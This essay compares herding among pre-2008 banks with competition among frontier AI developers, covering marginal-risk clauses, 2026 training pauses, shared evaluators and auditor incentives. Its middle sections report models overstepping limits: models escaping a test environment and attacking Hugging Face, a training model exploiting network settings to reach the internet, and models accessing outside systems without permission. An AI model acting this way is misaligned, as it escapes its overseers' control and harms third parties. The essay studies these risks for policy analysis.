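Anthropic's requirement for extra approval makes it harder for the company to routinely use rivals as an excuse. If it bases a decision on marginal risk while the industry's overall risk is high, it must also report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits justify going ahead, and what it has done to encourage regulation. These steps make Anthropic explain its decision, but they don't limit how much risk it can accept.

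Mowshowitz objected that people had relied on Anthropic's original promises, and that breaking them made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He gave the company credit for admitting the change in advance, but reported a worry among outsiders that if Anthropic couldn't make such a commitment, nobody else would. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, has pointed out that earlier versions also warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones. The original promise was therefore weaker than many people thought, but the warning did little to prevent disappointment.

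### Has a developer treated a rival's release as evidence of safety?

Under OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's policy, a rival's release does not count as evidence that a similar model is safe. OpenAI wrote that a rival's release of a dangerous model without adequate safeguards could significantly increase the risk of severe harm and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce that risk. Anthropic likewise feared that less careful developers would set the pace.

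OpenAI's clause works in nearly the reverse way to an information cascade. In the three-firm example, the third firm launched because its rivals' launches made the product look safer. Under the clause, OpenAI may relax its safeguards when a rival's release makes the world more dangerous, because the safeguards then prevent less harm. Better tests showing that the rival's model was dangerous would stop the third firm, but they might give OpenAI the confirmation it needs to use the clause.

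OpenAI and Anthropic come closest to learning from rivals when they compare safeguards. OpenAI's committee looks at public evidence of the safeguards on other companies' models, and Anthropic may have to compare its own safeguards with competitors'. A developer that found a rival's safeguard worked well could reasonably copy it. Relying on evidence about a safeguard is much better than relying only on the fact that a rival has released a model.

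Both clauses also let a company change its standard after setting it. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain that organisations normally first set criteria for how much risk is acceptable and then compare each risk with them. They warn that emerging safety practices for frontier AI are often misaligned with these established methods. A bank would have the same problem if it raised its limit whenever a competitor took a bigger position. UBS might have had this problem if its board had approved the higher limits its traders wanted.

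Published rules can't show what managers say to one another before a launch. A company might be embarrassed to admit that it had relied on a competitor's judgement, and a manager who felt reassured by a rival's release might not notice. Investigators of the banks had to read private messages and question executives under oath to get beyond the official explanations. The public evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic points to competition and marginal risk, but it can't rule out that their staff have sometimes been reassured by other companies' releases.

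### The pauses and delays of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during testing. If OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check, one developer learned from another's bad news.

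Early in August, OpenAI faced a second problem. Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the attack, did so well in preliminary tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model at that level might, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had slowed model development. For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold. OpenAI gave the attack and its tests of Astra as the immediate reasons. It did not say that a rival's conduct had influenced the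 pause, and did not invoke its clause on marginal risk.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for a complete halt to development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI let some training of Astra continue under stricter security. This didn't clearly break the rule, because OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might be Critical, but it shows how much discretion a company has when the evidence is uncertain.

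The new safeguards were expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model took about 20% as much computing power as running it, so monitoring would add roughly $20 million to every $100 million spent running the model. A competitor that didn't monitor its models could spend that money on improving them. OpenAI adopted the safeguards without waiting for its rivals to accept the same cost.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down. He later summarised his proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would give independent evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, democratic governments would work with industry to control the pace of AI, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety. Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has since begun working with such evaluators.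 The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and several AI companies, recommended similar steps for the industry.

In another incident at OpenAI, on 20 September, a model in training exploited a mistake in the network settings and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, also gave a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as an example of a model the company had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company acknowledged that its new requirements slowed releases.

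Anthropic was also moving towards a broader limit. In October it announced plans for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). The company thought that rules against releasing dangerous models might not be enough if research itself moved too fast.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the company had put off pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, until at least January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research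 on future ones, to help prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement.

The delay was substantial but limited. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued and would make up for part of the lost time. Anthropic also kept releasing updated models during the autumn, while Amodei was calling for a slower pace. He said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

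Amodei still wanted Congress to act, and proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself and how quickly the frontier advanced. Prince had called stopping alone impossible, but Anthropic stopped part of its work before it had the rule it wanted. But a six-week delay is much easier to accept than giving up an entire line of business, so it doesn't show that Anthropic could hold back for a year while its competitors carried on.

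### Did one company's caution lead to another's?

AI companies may have adopted the restrictions of 2026 independently, even though the restrictions came one after another, as releases do. An attack by its models in July and a breach of its network controls in September caused OpenAI's two known training pauses. Anthropic had found similar failures in its own tests. Two companies with increasingly capable models and imperfect security could both decide to slow down without influencing each other, just as banks that use the same model of house prices could make similar decisions independently.

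Anthropic's November delay is more likely to have been a response to OpenAI's pause, because Amodei said no safety incident had caused it. But he had already argued for a slower pace in September, so he may have been acting on his own advice. Nothing in his explanation suggests that he ordered the delay because of that pause.

OpenAI's restraint could still have made the delay easier. Suppose a six-week delay would cost Anthropic $500 million in lost business if OpenAI released a better model in the meantime, but only $100 million if it didn't. Once OpenAI had publicly held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the smaller loss became more likely. Under Anthropic's own policy, a rival's pause could have a similar effect in future. Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model only while it has a significant lead, and a rival's pause would make that lead last longer. The kind of competition that pushed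 Citigroup to keep lending can also make it easier for companies to slow down, as long as they can see one another doing so.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement a few hours after Amodei's essay. They proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become. They had probably begun work on the proposal before the essay appeared, since a few hours is little time to develop one. Amodei may have influenced the timing of their statement more than its content.

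Investors didn't seem to punish Anthropic for slowing down. The company had listed on the stock market on 19 November, and its shares jumped on news of the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Shares can move for many reasons on a single day, and a rising price doesn't show that Anthropic avoided the loss of staff and clients that Prince had feared at Citigroup. Still, the rise is some evidence against the idea that investors always demand the fastest possible release.

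Amodei argues that companies can make caution attractive to their rivals, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If so, competition for staff, the pressure Prince described, would here push companies towards safety.

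Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but doubts that it makes Anthropic's overall strategy a good one. Anthropic also builds some of the most powerful models, so rivals may copy its speed as well as its precautions, which he thinks are still far too weak. He also points out that job candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead the companies they turn down to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. Those companies might still adopt the practice, and Mowshowitz thinks the results would usually be good, but their evidence would be much weaker than they believed.

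## What carries over from banks to AI developers

Four problems in banking before the crisis could also arise at frontier AI developers. Firms judged their risk against their rivals' instead of a fixed limit, cautious firms lost business, investors relied on the same few rating agencies, and several good years made bad loans look safe. Each problem depended on conditions in finance that AI companies share to varying degrees.

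### Measuring risk against a rival

UBS's attempt to match the leaders' revenue could do so much damage because most of its businesses had no fixed limit on position size. Engineers whose work can kill people usually start from a fixed limit. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a goal set during planning. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, according to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

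AI has no accepted figure like this. Most standards for managing AI risk were written for narrower systems, and Ziosi and colleagues say there is little stable scientific consensus on which to base new ones. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe for civilisation at 10% to 25%. He was guessing about the technology as a whole, not about one Anthropic model, but engineers would not open a bridge that had so high a chance of failing.

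OpenAI and Anthropic have fixed thresholds for when a model counts as dangerous. Rivals have more effect on what happens after a model crosses a threshold, when OpenAI may adjust its safeguards and Anthropic's promise to delay may lapse. AI therefore partly meets the condition, because limits exist but some of them loosen or lapse when competition is strongest.

Suppose two developers each have a model that could help someone make a weapon. If one releases its model, the yearly chance of a disaster is 4%. If both do, it is 5%, because most people who would misuse the second model could have used the first. Each developer is willing to add up to 2 percentage points of risk. If each expects the other to release, each calculates that its own release adds only 1 point, so both release and the chance of a disaster reaches 5%. Neither would have released its model alone.

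The best argument for taking rivals into account is that it makes more sense in AI than it did in banking. A rival's release can reduce the harm a developer prevents by holding back, whereas Merrill Lynch's holdings of tranches did not make UBS's any safer.

This argument works for misuse but not for accidents. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the fact that Anthropic's models had also breached real systems did not reduce the harm. A developer could reasonably consider its rivals when deciding how strictly to guard against criminals misusing its models, but it would still need a fixed limit on the chance that those models will do something dangerous without being asked.

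Elon Musk applied similar reasoning to whether he should build AI. In June 2025 he said he had been dragging his feet because he didn't want to make the Terminator films come true, but had realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and preferred to take part (quoted in *Making Sense of the Death Race*). Another well-funded competitor can make the others hurry, even if Musk was right that he couldn't stop AI.

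### What it costs to hold back

Prince thought Citigroup couldn't stop making buyout loans because its bankers would leave and take their clients with them. The loss would have been quick and hard to reverse. An AI developer that holds back can also lose a customer quickly. After Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms for using its AI, TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that OpenAI and Google were said to be negotiating to take up the arrangement. That dispute was about limits on military use, not the release of a dangerous model, but the commercial risk is much the same.

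Other customers may find it harder to move, because AI systems learn their users' habits over time and companies build their work around them (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026, *AI Safety and Competition*). Most existing customers should therefore stay with a developer through a short delay, but the difficulty of switching makes a long delay worse, because customers who sign with a rival in the meantime will be hard to win back.

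A pause in development may set a developer back further than a pause in releases. A developer with better models can use them to write code and do research, so it builds the next model faster. A rival that falls behind has to catch up with a company that is speeding up. Citigroup didn't face quite this problem, since making a buyout loan did little to improve the next one.

It is hard to say how large these losses would be. In 2026 the US government suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to enforce export controls and made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Customers who lost access had a reason to try a competitor, so comparing their spending before and after would be a good test of Prince's claim. The test would be imperfect because customers may be more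 patient with a company that the government stopped than with one that stopped itself. Investors, at least, didn't seem worried by Anthropic's six-week delay in November.

### A model of two developers

Choi and colleagues show how competition can make companies release AI too early even when both would rather wait. In their model, two firms each choose to deploy in the first period or the second. Either firm's technology may be unsafe. An unsafe technology could cause a catastrophe, and the firm would bear only part of the loss. If a firm deploys early, everyone finds out whether its technology is safe, and it can withdraw an unsafe one before the second period. If it waits, it can run tests first, but the results may be wrong. The firm that deploys first gets a larger share of the market.

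They also assume that early deployment loses money on average in the period when it happens. Suppose the average loss is $100 million per firm, including liability. Each technology has a 70% chance of being safe, and a firm that waits can find out for certain from tests whether its own is safe. If both technologies are safe, deploying before the rival, or at the same time instead of after it, is worth an extra $200 million.

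If the two risks are independent, both technologies are safe 49% of the time. The advantage of moving early is worth $98 million on average, slightly less than the cost, so both firms wait. If the technologies are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, both are safe 70% of the time. The advantage is worth $140 million on average, so both firms deploy early. Neither gains market share because they moved together, and each is $100 million worse off than if both had waited.

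In the model, a race becomes more likely as the firms' technologies grow more alike and as the first firm's advantage grows. Similarity matters because a developer that believes its own AI system is safe has more reason to expect a similar rival system to be safe too, and therefore more to gain from getting ahead.

Sometimes a firm will deploy early only if it expects its rival to. Choi and colleagues call the result a race driven by fear of missing out. Two firms in this position may both wait or both rush, depending on what each expects of the other, and neither then has a reason to switch. A credible sign that a rival is waiting might be enough to stop this sort of race. It would not help in the $140 million example, where a firm gains by moving early whatever its rival does. In that case Prince would have needed a rule, because other banks' stopping would only have left more deals for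 Citigroup to win.

Firms in the model can also make the opposite mistake and deploy later than would be best for their combined profits. This can happen when their technologies are very similar and tests are poor, because each firm may wait to learn from the other's experience whether its own product is safe. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the firms go from racing to waiting for each other, and finally to a point where neither would deploy early even if they decided together.

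It isn't clear which of these describes frontier AI. Developers have strong reasons to be first, and their systems are fairly similar, which points towards a race. But the model assumes that one period of use reveals whether a system is safe, and that withdrawing it ends the harm. If a dangerous flaw could stay hidden for years, a developer would learn little from a rival's release and have less reason to wait for it.

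Other models suggest that competition is only part of the problem. Choi and colleagues describe work by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) in which there is effectively one developer, overseen by a regulator. A tax equal to the harm that the developer might cause others doesn't work well in this model, because the two disagree about the danger and the regulator can't observe what the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues instead propose separate rules for testing a system and for releasing it. They would want regulation even if one company had the whole market.

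### Staff who want a slower pace

Prince expected bankers to leave a bank that was too cautious, but many AI employees have asked for more caution. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of rival developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". That day's list, which the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total soon passed 1,200. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement.

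The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, but they didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. Their reason resembled Prince's. Each company and country, they said, was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

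The letter is good evidence that many insiders see a competitive trap, but weaker evidence that staff are restraining their employers. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. Employees took little risk by asking for what their bosses also wanted, although almost a quarter of the first signatories chose to stay anonymous.

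The Pentagon dispute shows more clearly how staff can help a holdout. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging limits on military AI while their own companies were reportedly negotiating for the work. They wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". If a company's willingness to hold back depends on what it expects rivals to do, a public letter from a rival's staff can make holding back easier. No such group of bankers at Citigroup's competitors asked their firms to leave the buyout market too.

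Some researchers have gone further and resigned. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, left in May 2024, said publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic. A company that appears careless suffers by losing people like him, as Amodei argues about competition for staff. But a researcher who moves from one frontier developer to another doesn't slow the race, and may help the second developer build its next model sooner.

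*Making Sense of the Death Race* argues that competition explains less than the companies claim. It accepts that an engineer might reason that someone else will build a dangerous system anyway, so he may as well have the salary. But it puts more weight on optimism, on an industry that has grown used to extreme risks, and on people who repeat warnings without really believing them. It also points out that engineers now say China would build the technology first, which was not the reason people gave when OpenAI began.

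If they are right, some talk of competitive pressure is an excuse, and a rule that restrained every company would meet more resistance than the letter suggests. But unlike Prince at the commission's hearing, AI executives are asking for limits before a disaster, when a government could still act on their request.

### When developers share an evaluator

Moody's and S&P could mislead so many investors because nearly everyone used the same few agencies and often did little checking of their own. Frontier developers are starting to share outside testers too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

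Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*). It also named SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. A month later OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether models might secretly work against their developers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will examine models during training.

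An evaluator that works for several developers can miss the same kind of problem at each one. Different evaluators may also overlook the same evidence if they use similar AI agents to read a developer's records. When METR staff and another researcher investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had only six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the researchers said the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident.

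In 2026 several companies had trouble containing their models during tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models reached other organisations' systems without permission during evaluations. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed tests in which models went beyond the environment meant to contain them. A shared tester or a common way of setting up tests could cause such failures at several companies, but companies can also make similar mistakes independently, and the disclosures don't establish a common cause.

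Sharing an evaluator also has advantages. METR can hold two developers to the same standard and may notice that one is doing something the other has learned to avoid. But Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six METR employees at Anthropic work in isolation, and that even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see what they are doing. This separation protects trade secrets but makes it harder for METR to apply what it learns at one company to another.

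The rating agencies' customers mostly saw a letter grade. METR will publish its reasoning, and AI developers run many tests of their own, so one evaluator's error should be easier to find. This is the best reason to expect that relying on the same evaluators will do less harm in AI than it did in banking. But errors will be easier to find only if evaluators can see and publish enough, and the developers still largely decide how much they can.

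Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio, which has a lower tier of access, needs approval to publish. Mother Jones reports that Apollo may work inside OpenAI for four months, but that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to and may withhold information for several reasons. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the magazine took these details largely from the companies' own announcements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

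Six evaluators may be too few, even with full access. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, objected that banks get whole teams of examiners, whereas six people would spend most of their time just keeping up (quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Bank examiners also work for a regulator, so the bank can't ask them to leave.

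### Who picks the auditor

Banks could shop for ratings because they chose the agencies, paid them, and benefited from good ratings. Under the White House accord, AI companies could also choose and pay their evaluators. Companies that signed it agreed to use an outside auditor or evaluator, but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies, provide for the government to choose or approve evaluators, or require companies to publish the results.

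Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with very different audits, as Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO*. One might give an evaluator broad access, while the other might hire the firm that designed its controls and ask it to examine only a few of them. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers' firms stand to gain from stricter rules on who can audit, but McDaniel had made almost the same complaint to Moody's board.

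Suppose a strict auditor would find a problem serious enough to cause a delay in one release in five, and a lenient auditor in one release in twenty. If each delay costs $100 million, delays would cost the developer an average of $20 million per release with the strict auditor and $5 million with the lenient one. The developer would save money by hiring the lenient auditor even if it charged $10 million more per release, unless the problems it missed proved expensive later.

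Developers can also shop for favorable evaluations without changing auditors. OpenAI gave each of its four evaluators different terms, which may reflect their different jobs. But a company could give the broadest access to whichever evaluator it expected to be least critical. An outsider who saw four respected evaluators listed might not notice that the most demanding one had very little access.

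Anthropic's relationship with Accenture creates a different conflict of interest. Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture employees would be trained on its model Claude and that the two firms would form a joint business group, so Accenture was helping to sell Claude before Anthropic asked it to evaluate Claude's safety. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the Anthropic deal, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years and acknowledged that such work had no settled way of being funded. Accenture has many other clients, so it depends less on Anthropic than a small evaluator might, but a critical report could still hurt its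 consulting business.

As late as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were also seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, according to people quoted in the Indian Express article *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full texts. Both were worried that evaluators might take secrets to competitors. One idea under discussion was to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would make shared errors less likely but make each evaluator more dependent on a single client.

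Shopping for a lenient evaluator is probably less of a danger now than shopping for ratings was in the mortgage market, because a favourable report doesn't yet bring much legal benefit. There are also few respected evaluators, so people would notice if a developer stopped using one such as METR. Both protections could weaken if a clean audit began to bring legal benefits and new firms appeared to supply one.

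California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency. That would make misconduct easier to report, but it wouldn't stop a company from choosing its auditor. The original version of another California bill, SB 813, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, who would then get some protection from lawsuits. If developers could choose among several approved bodies, they would have a reason to look for the most lenient, much as banks did with rating agencies once regulators had made a top rating valuable. Illinois's SB 315 should be judged with the same problem in mind, because an audit requirement does little to stop a developer from seeking a lenient auditor if the developer pays the auditor and can replace it the following year.

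### What thirty quiet releases can show

Bad mortgages looked safe for years because rising house prices let borrowers refinance. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans, and 20 of the borrowers can't afford the payments. While prices rise, those 20 can borrow more against their houses, pay off the old loans, and keep making payments for another year or two. The original lender's books show 100 good loans. When prices fall, the 20 can't refinance, and they default at about the same time.

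AI developers have a shorter record. Suppose they have made 30 major releases without a catastrophe. If every release carried the same independent risk *p*, the chance of getting through all 30 would be (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. So at 95% confidence, the record rules out a risk above about 9.5% per release, but not a lower one.

The risk may be far below 10%. If it were 1%, 30 releases would have a 74% chance of all being quiet, so the record provides little evidence about risks of that size. But 30 more releases would then carry a 26% chance of at least one catastrophe. Developers would need about 300 quiet releases to bring the limit down to 1%, and about 300,000 to reach the bridge engineers' figure of 1 in 100,000.

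The risks are probably not independent. Developers train their models in similar ways and may rely on the same evaluators, so many models could share the same undiscovered flaw. If the 30 releases belonged to only five families, and the models in each family were either all safe or all dangerous, the record would amount to five trials. The upper limit would then be about 45% for each family.

The risk is also unlikely to be constant. A weak model can't do much damage even if its safeguards are useless, so we learn little from the early releases about how well safeguards would work on a stronger model. If the risk rose by a tenth with each release, the same record would be compatible with a risk of about 1.7% for the first release and 27% for the thirtieth. Safeguards have also improved, so the risk might have fallen instead, but we can't tell which happened from a count of quiet releases.

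The strongest objection to the comparison with mortgages is that nobody has to rely on such a count. Developers test their models before release, and large numbers of people use them every day, so companies have plenty of evidence about common failures. Judging by Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%, the heads of these companies don't seem to have been reassured by the record. Investors and legislators who see only the absence of disaster are more likely to be falsely reassured.

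California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. No court has tested that claim, but even a few such incidents are useful evidence, like the late payments that led JPMorgan to cut its subprime holdings before most of the losses occurred.

But people can draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. Nolan reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its own, days before OpenAI connected the activity to its tests. Someone who counted only catastrophes would record another safe outcome, even though OpenAI's controls had failed. Similarly, a bad loan turned out well for its lender when somebody else's refinancing paid it off.

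## What does not carry over from banks to AI developers

During the mortgage boom, a new lender could pay off another lender's bad loan, and in 2008 governments covered many of the remaining losses. No government could cover the losses from an AI catastrophe. The prospect of a rescue gave banks a reason to herd that AI developers mostly lack, but other differences between the two industries are less reassuring.

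### Why banks gain by failing together

Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007) explained in *Too many to fail* how the prospect of a rescue can lead banks to take the same risks. In their model, two banks each choose which of two industries to lend to. If one bank fails, the other can buy it, so the regulator need not step in. If both fail, no healthy bank is left to buy them. The regulator could sell their assets to outside investors, but outsiders would manage them less well, so a rescue may cost less.

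Suppose two banks each have a 10% chance of failing, and a failed bank is rescued only if both fail. A rescue is worth $2 billion to a failed bank's owners, and buying a failed rival cheaply is worth $500 million. If the banks lend to different industries and the risks are independent, each has a 9% chance of surviving while its rival fails, which is worth $45 million, and a 1% chance of failing alongside it, which is worth $20 million. The total is $65 million. If they lend to the same industry, then when one fails, both do, and a 10% chance of rescue is worth $200 million. So they choose the same industry, and the chance that both fail rises from 1% to 10%.

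The regulator would like to promise never to rescue a bank, because banks that believed the promise would lend to different industries. But once both banks have failed, a rescue is still cheaper, so nobody believes it. The regulator could instead take a large share of any bank it saves. If that cut the value of a rescue to $300 million, lending to the same industry would be worth only $30 million, compared with $48 million for lending to different ones. Acharya and Yorulmazer point out that the regulator can't take too large a share, because owners with very small stakes have little reason to run a bank well.

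Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, found a similar problem with short-term borrowing. When banks can't renew their debts, a central bank can help by cutting interest rates. But a cut affects the whole economy, and much of the harm it does is the same whether it saves one bank or twenty, so a central bank will cut rates only if many banks are in trouble. "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles," they wrote, and quoted Prince's remark about dancing in a footnote. Prince talked about losing clients and staff, not about a rescue.

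Some evidence suggests that governments behave this way. Wenkemann (2018), in *Too Many to Fail*, cites a study of emerging markets in the 1990s that found governments were less likely to close or take over a bank if other banks were also weak. He suggests that the same incentive may help explain why several fairly small German banks made similar bets on American mortgage securities before 2007.

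In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, small banks have the most to gain from herding, because large banks can buy failed small banks but not the other way round. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite evidence that American regional banks followed 24 large banks into lending to poorer countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84. If small banks have the most to gain, the prospect of a rescue is a less convincing explanation for Bonfim and Kim's finding that only the largest banks herded in how they managed their funding.

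An AI developer gains nothing from sharing the blame with its rivals for a catastrophe that also kills its own executives and shareholders. In that respect, herding should be weaker among AI developers than it was among banks. But a financial bailout is conceivable, because AI companies' finances are closely linked. A developer that expected the state to bail out the whole industry would have more reason to match its rivals' spending, and the resulting debt might lead it to rush its releases.

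A government might also find it easier to punish one reckless developer than to shut down five at once, especially if much of the economy depended on them. Doing what everyone else does could therefore protect a company from regulators even when nobody can rescue it.

### Five developers at 1% each

Banks' combined losses grew as more of them held super senior tranches, because each lost money on its own holdings. But a catastrophe that ended civilisation could happen only once, whichever developer caused it, so the relevant risk is the chance that at least one developer causes it.

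Suppose five developers each run a 1% risk of causing such a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one developer causes it is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. But if one shared cause decides the outcome, such as a training method that is either safe for everyone or safe for no one, the chance stays at 1%.

The developers' risks may be partly correlated. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the shared training method has a flaw, and each flawed model independently has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each developer still runs a 1% risk. But if the flaw exists, any of the five developers' models could cause a catastrophe, so the risk of at least one catastrophe is 5% × (1 − 0.8⁵), or about 3.4%.

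| Source of the risk | Total with four developers | Total with five | Added by the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 3.9% | 4.9% | 0.96 points |
| Shared flaw that causes a catastrophe 20% of the time | 3.0% | 3.4% | 0.41 points |
| Shared cause that decides the outcome | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0 |

A regulator should want banks to make different bets, but this advice does not carry over to a catastrophe that any single AI developer could cause. If five banks each have an independent 1% chance of failing, at least one fails 4.9% of the time, but all five fail together only once in ten billion times. The surviving banks can usually take over a failed one. If all five make the same bet, there is a 1% chance that no bank survives. If five developers each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 4.9% with independent risks, but only 1%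 if they all made the same bet. Different methods would still help with smaller failures, since customers could switch to a model without the flaw.

### Does a rival's risk excuse another developer's?

The marginal-risk argument, that a release should be judged only by the danger it adds, is partly sensible, because a developer has little reason to guard information that anyone can find with a search engine. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says safety frameworks are especially valuable when a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

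In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the practice of judging a model's risk against that of a competitor's existing model. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six of them referred to this comparison, some only implicitly. Williams and colleagues thought it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

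Whether a second unguarded AI model increases the risk of misuse depends on how many criminals know about the first one and can use it. Suppose 20 people want a model's help to make a weapon, and each has a 0.2% chance of succeeding with an unguarded one. If all 20 can already use a rival's unguarded model, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 4%, and a second unguarded model adds nothing. But if only 12 of them know about the rival's model and can use it, the chance is about 2.4%. If a second developer then drops its safeguards and the other 8 can use its model, the chance rises to about 4%.

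The increase could be larger if the two models have different strengths. If the 12 people who can use both models combine them and raise their own chances of success to 0.3%, the total reaches about 5%. Williams and colleagues think two risky models would probably offer some extra benefit in combination, so a developer usually can't assume its own contribution is zero. That contribution may still be small enough to justify cheaper safeguards in some cases.

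The argument is weaker for loss of control, where a model acts dangerously without anyone asking it to. This can happen without anyone choosing between models, so if the risks are independent, the fifth developer adds almost its full 1% to the total risk. Williams and colleagues also warn that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies.

The fifth developer adds no risk only if its model would fail in exactly the cases where a rival's would have caused a catastrophe anyway. That is a weak reason to feel comfortable about releasing it. It is a better argument for a common rule, because if one shared cause determines whether all the models fail, the risk stays at 1% when one developer stops alone but disappears when all five stop.

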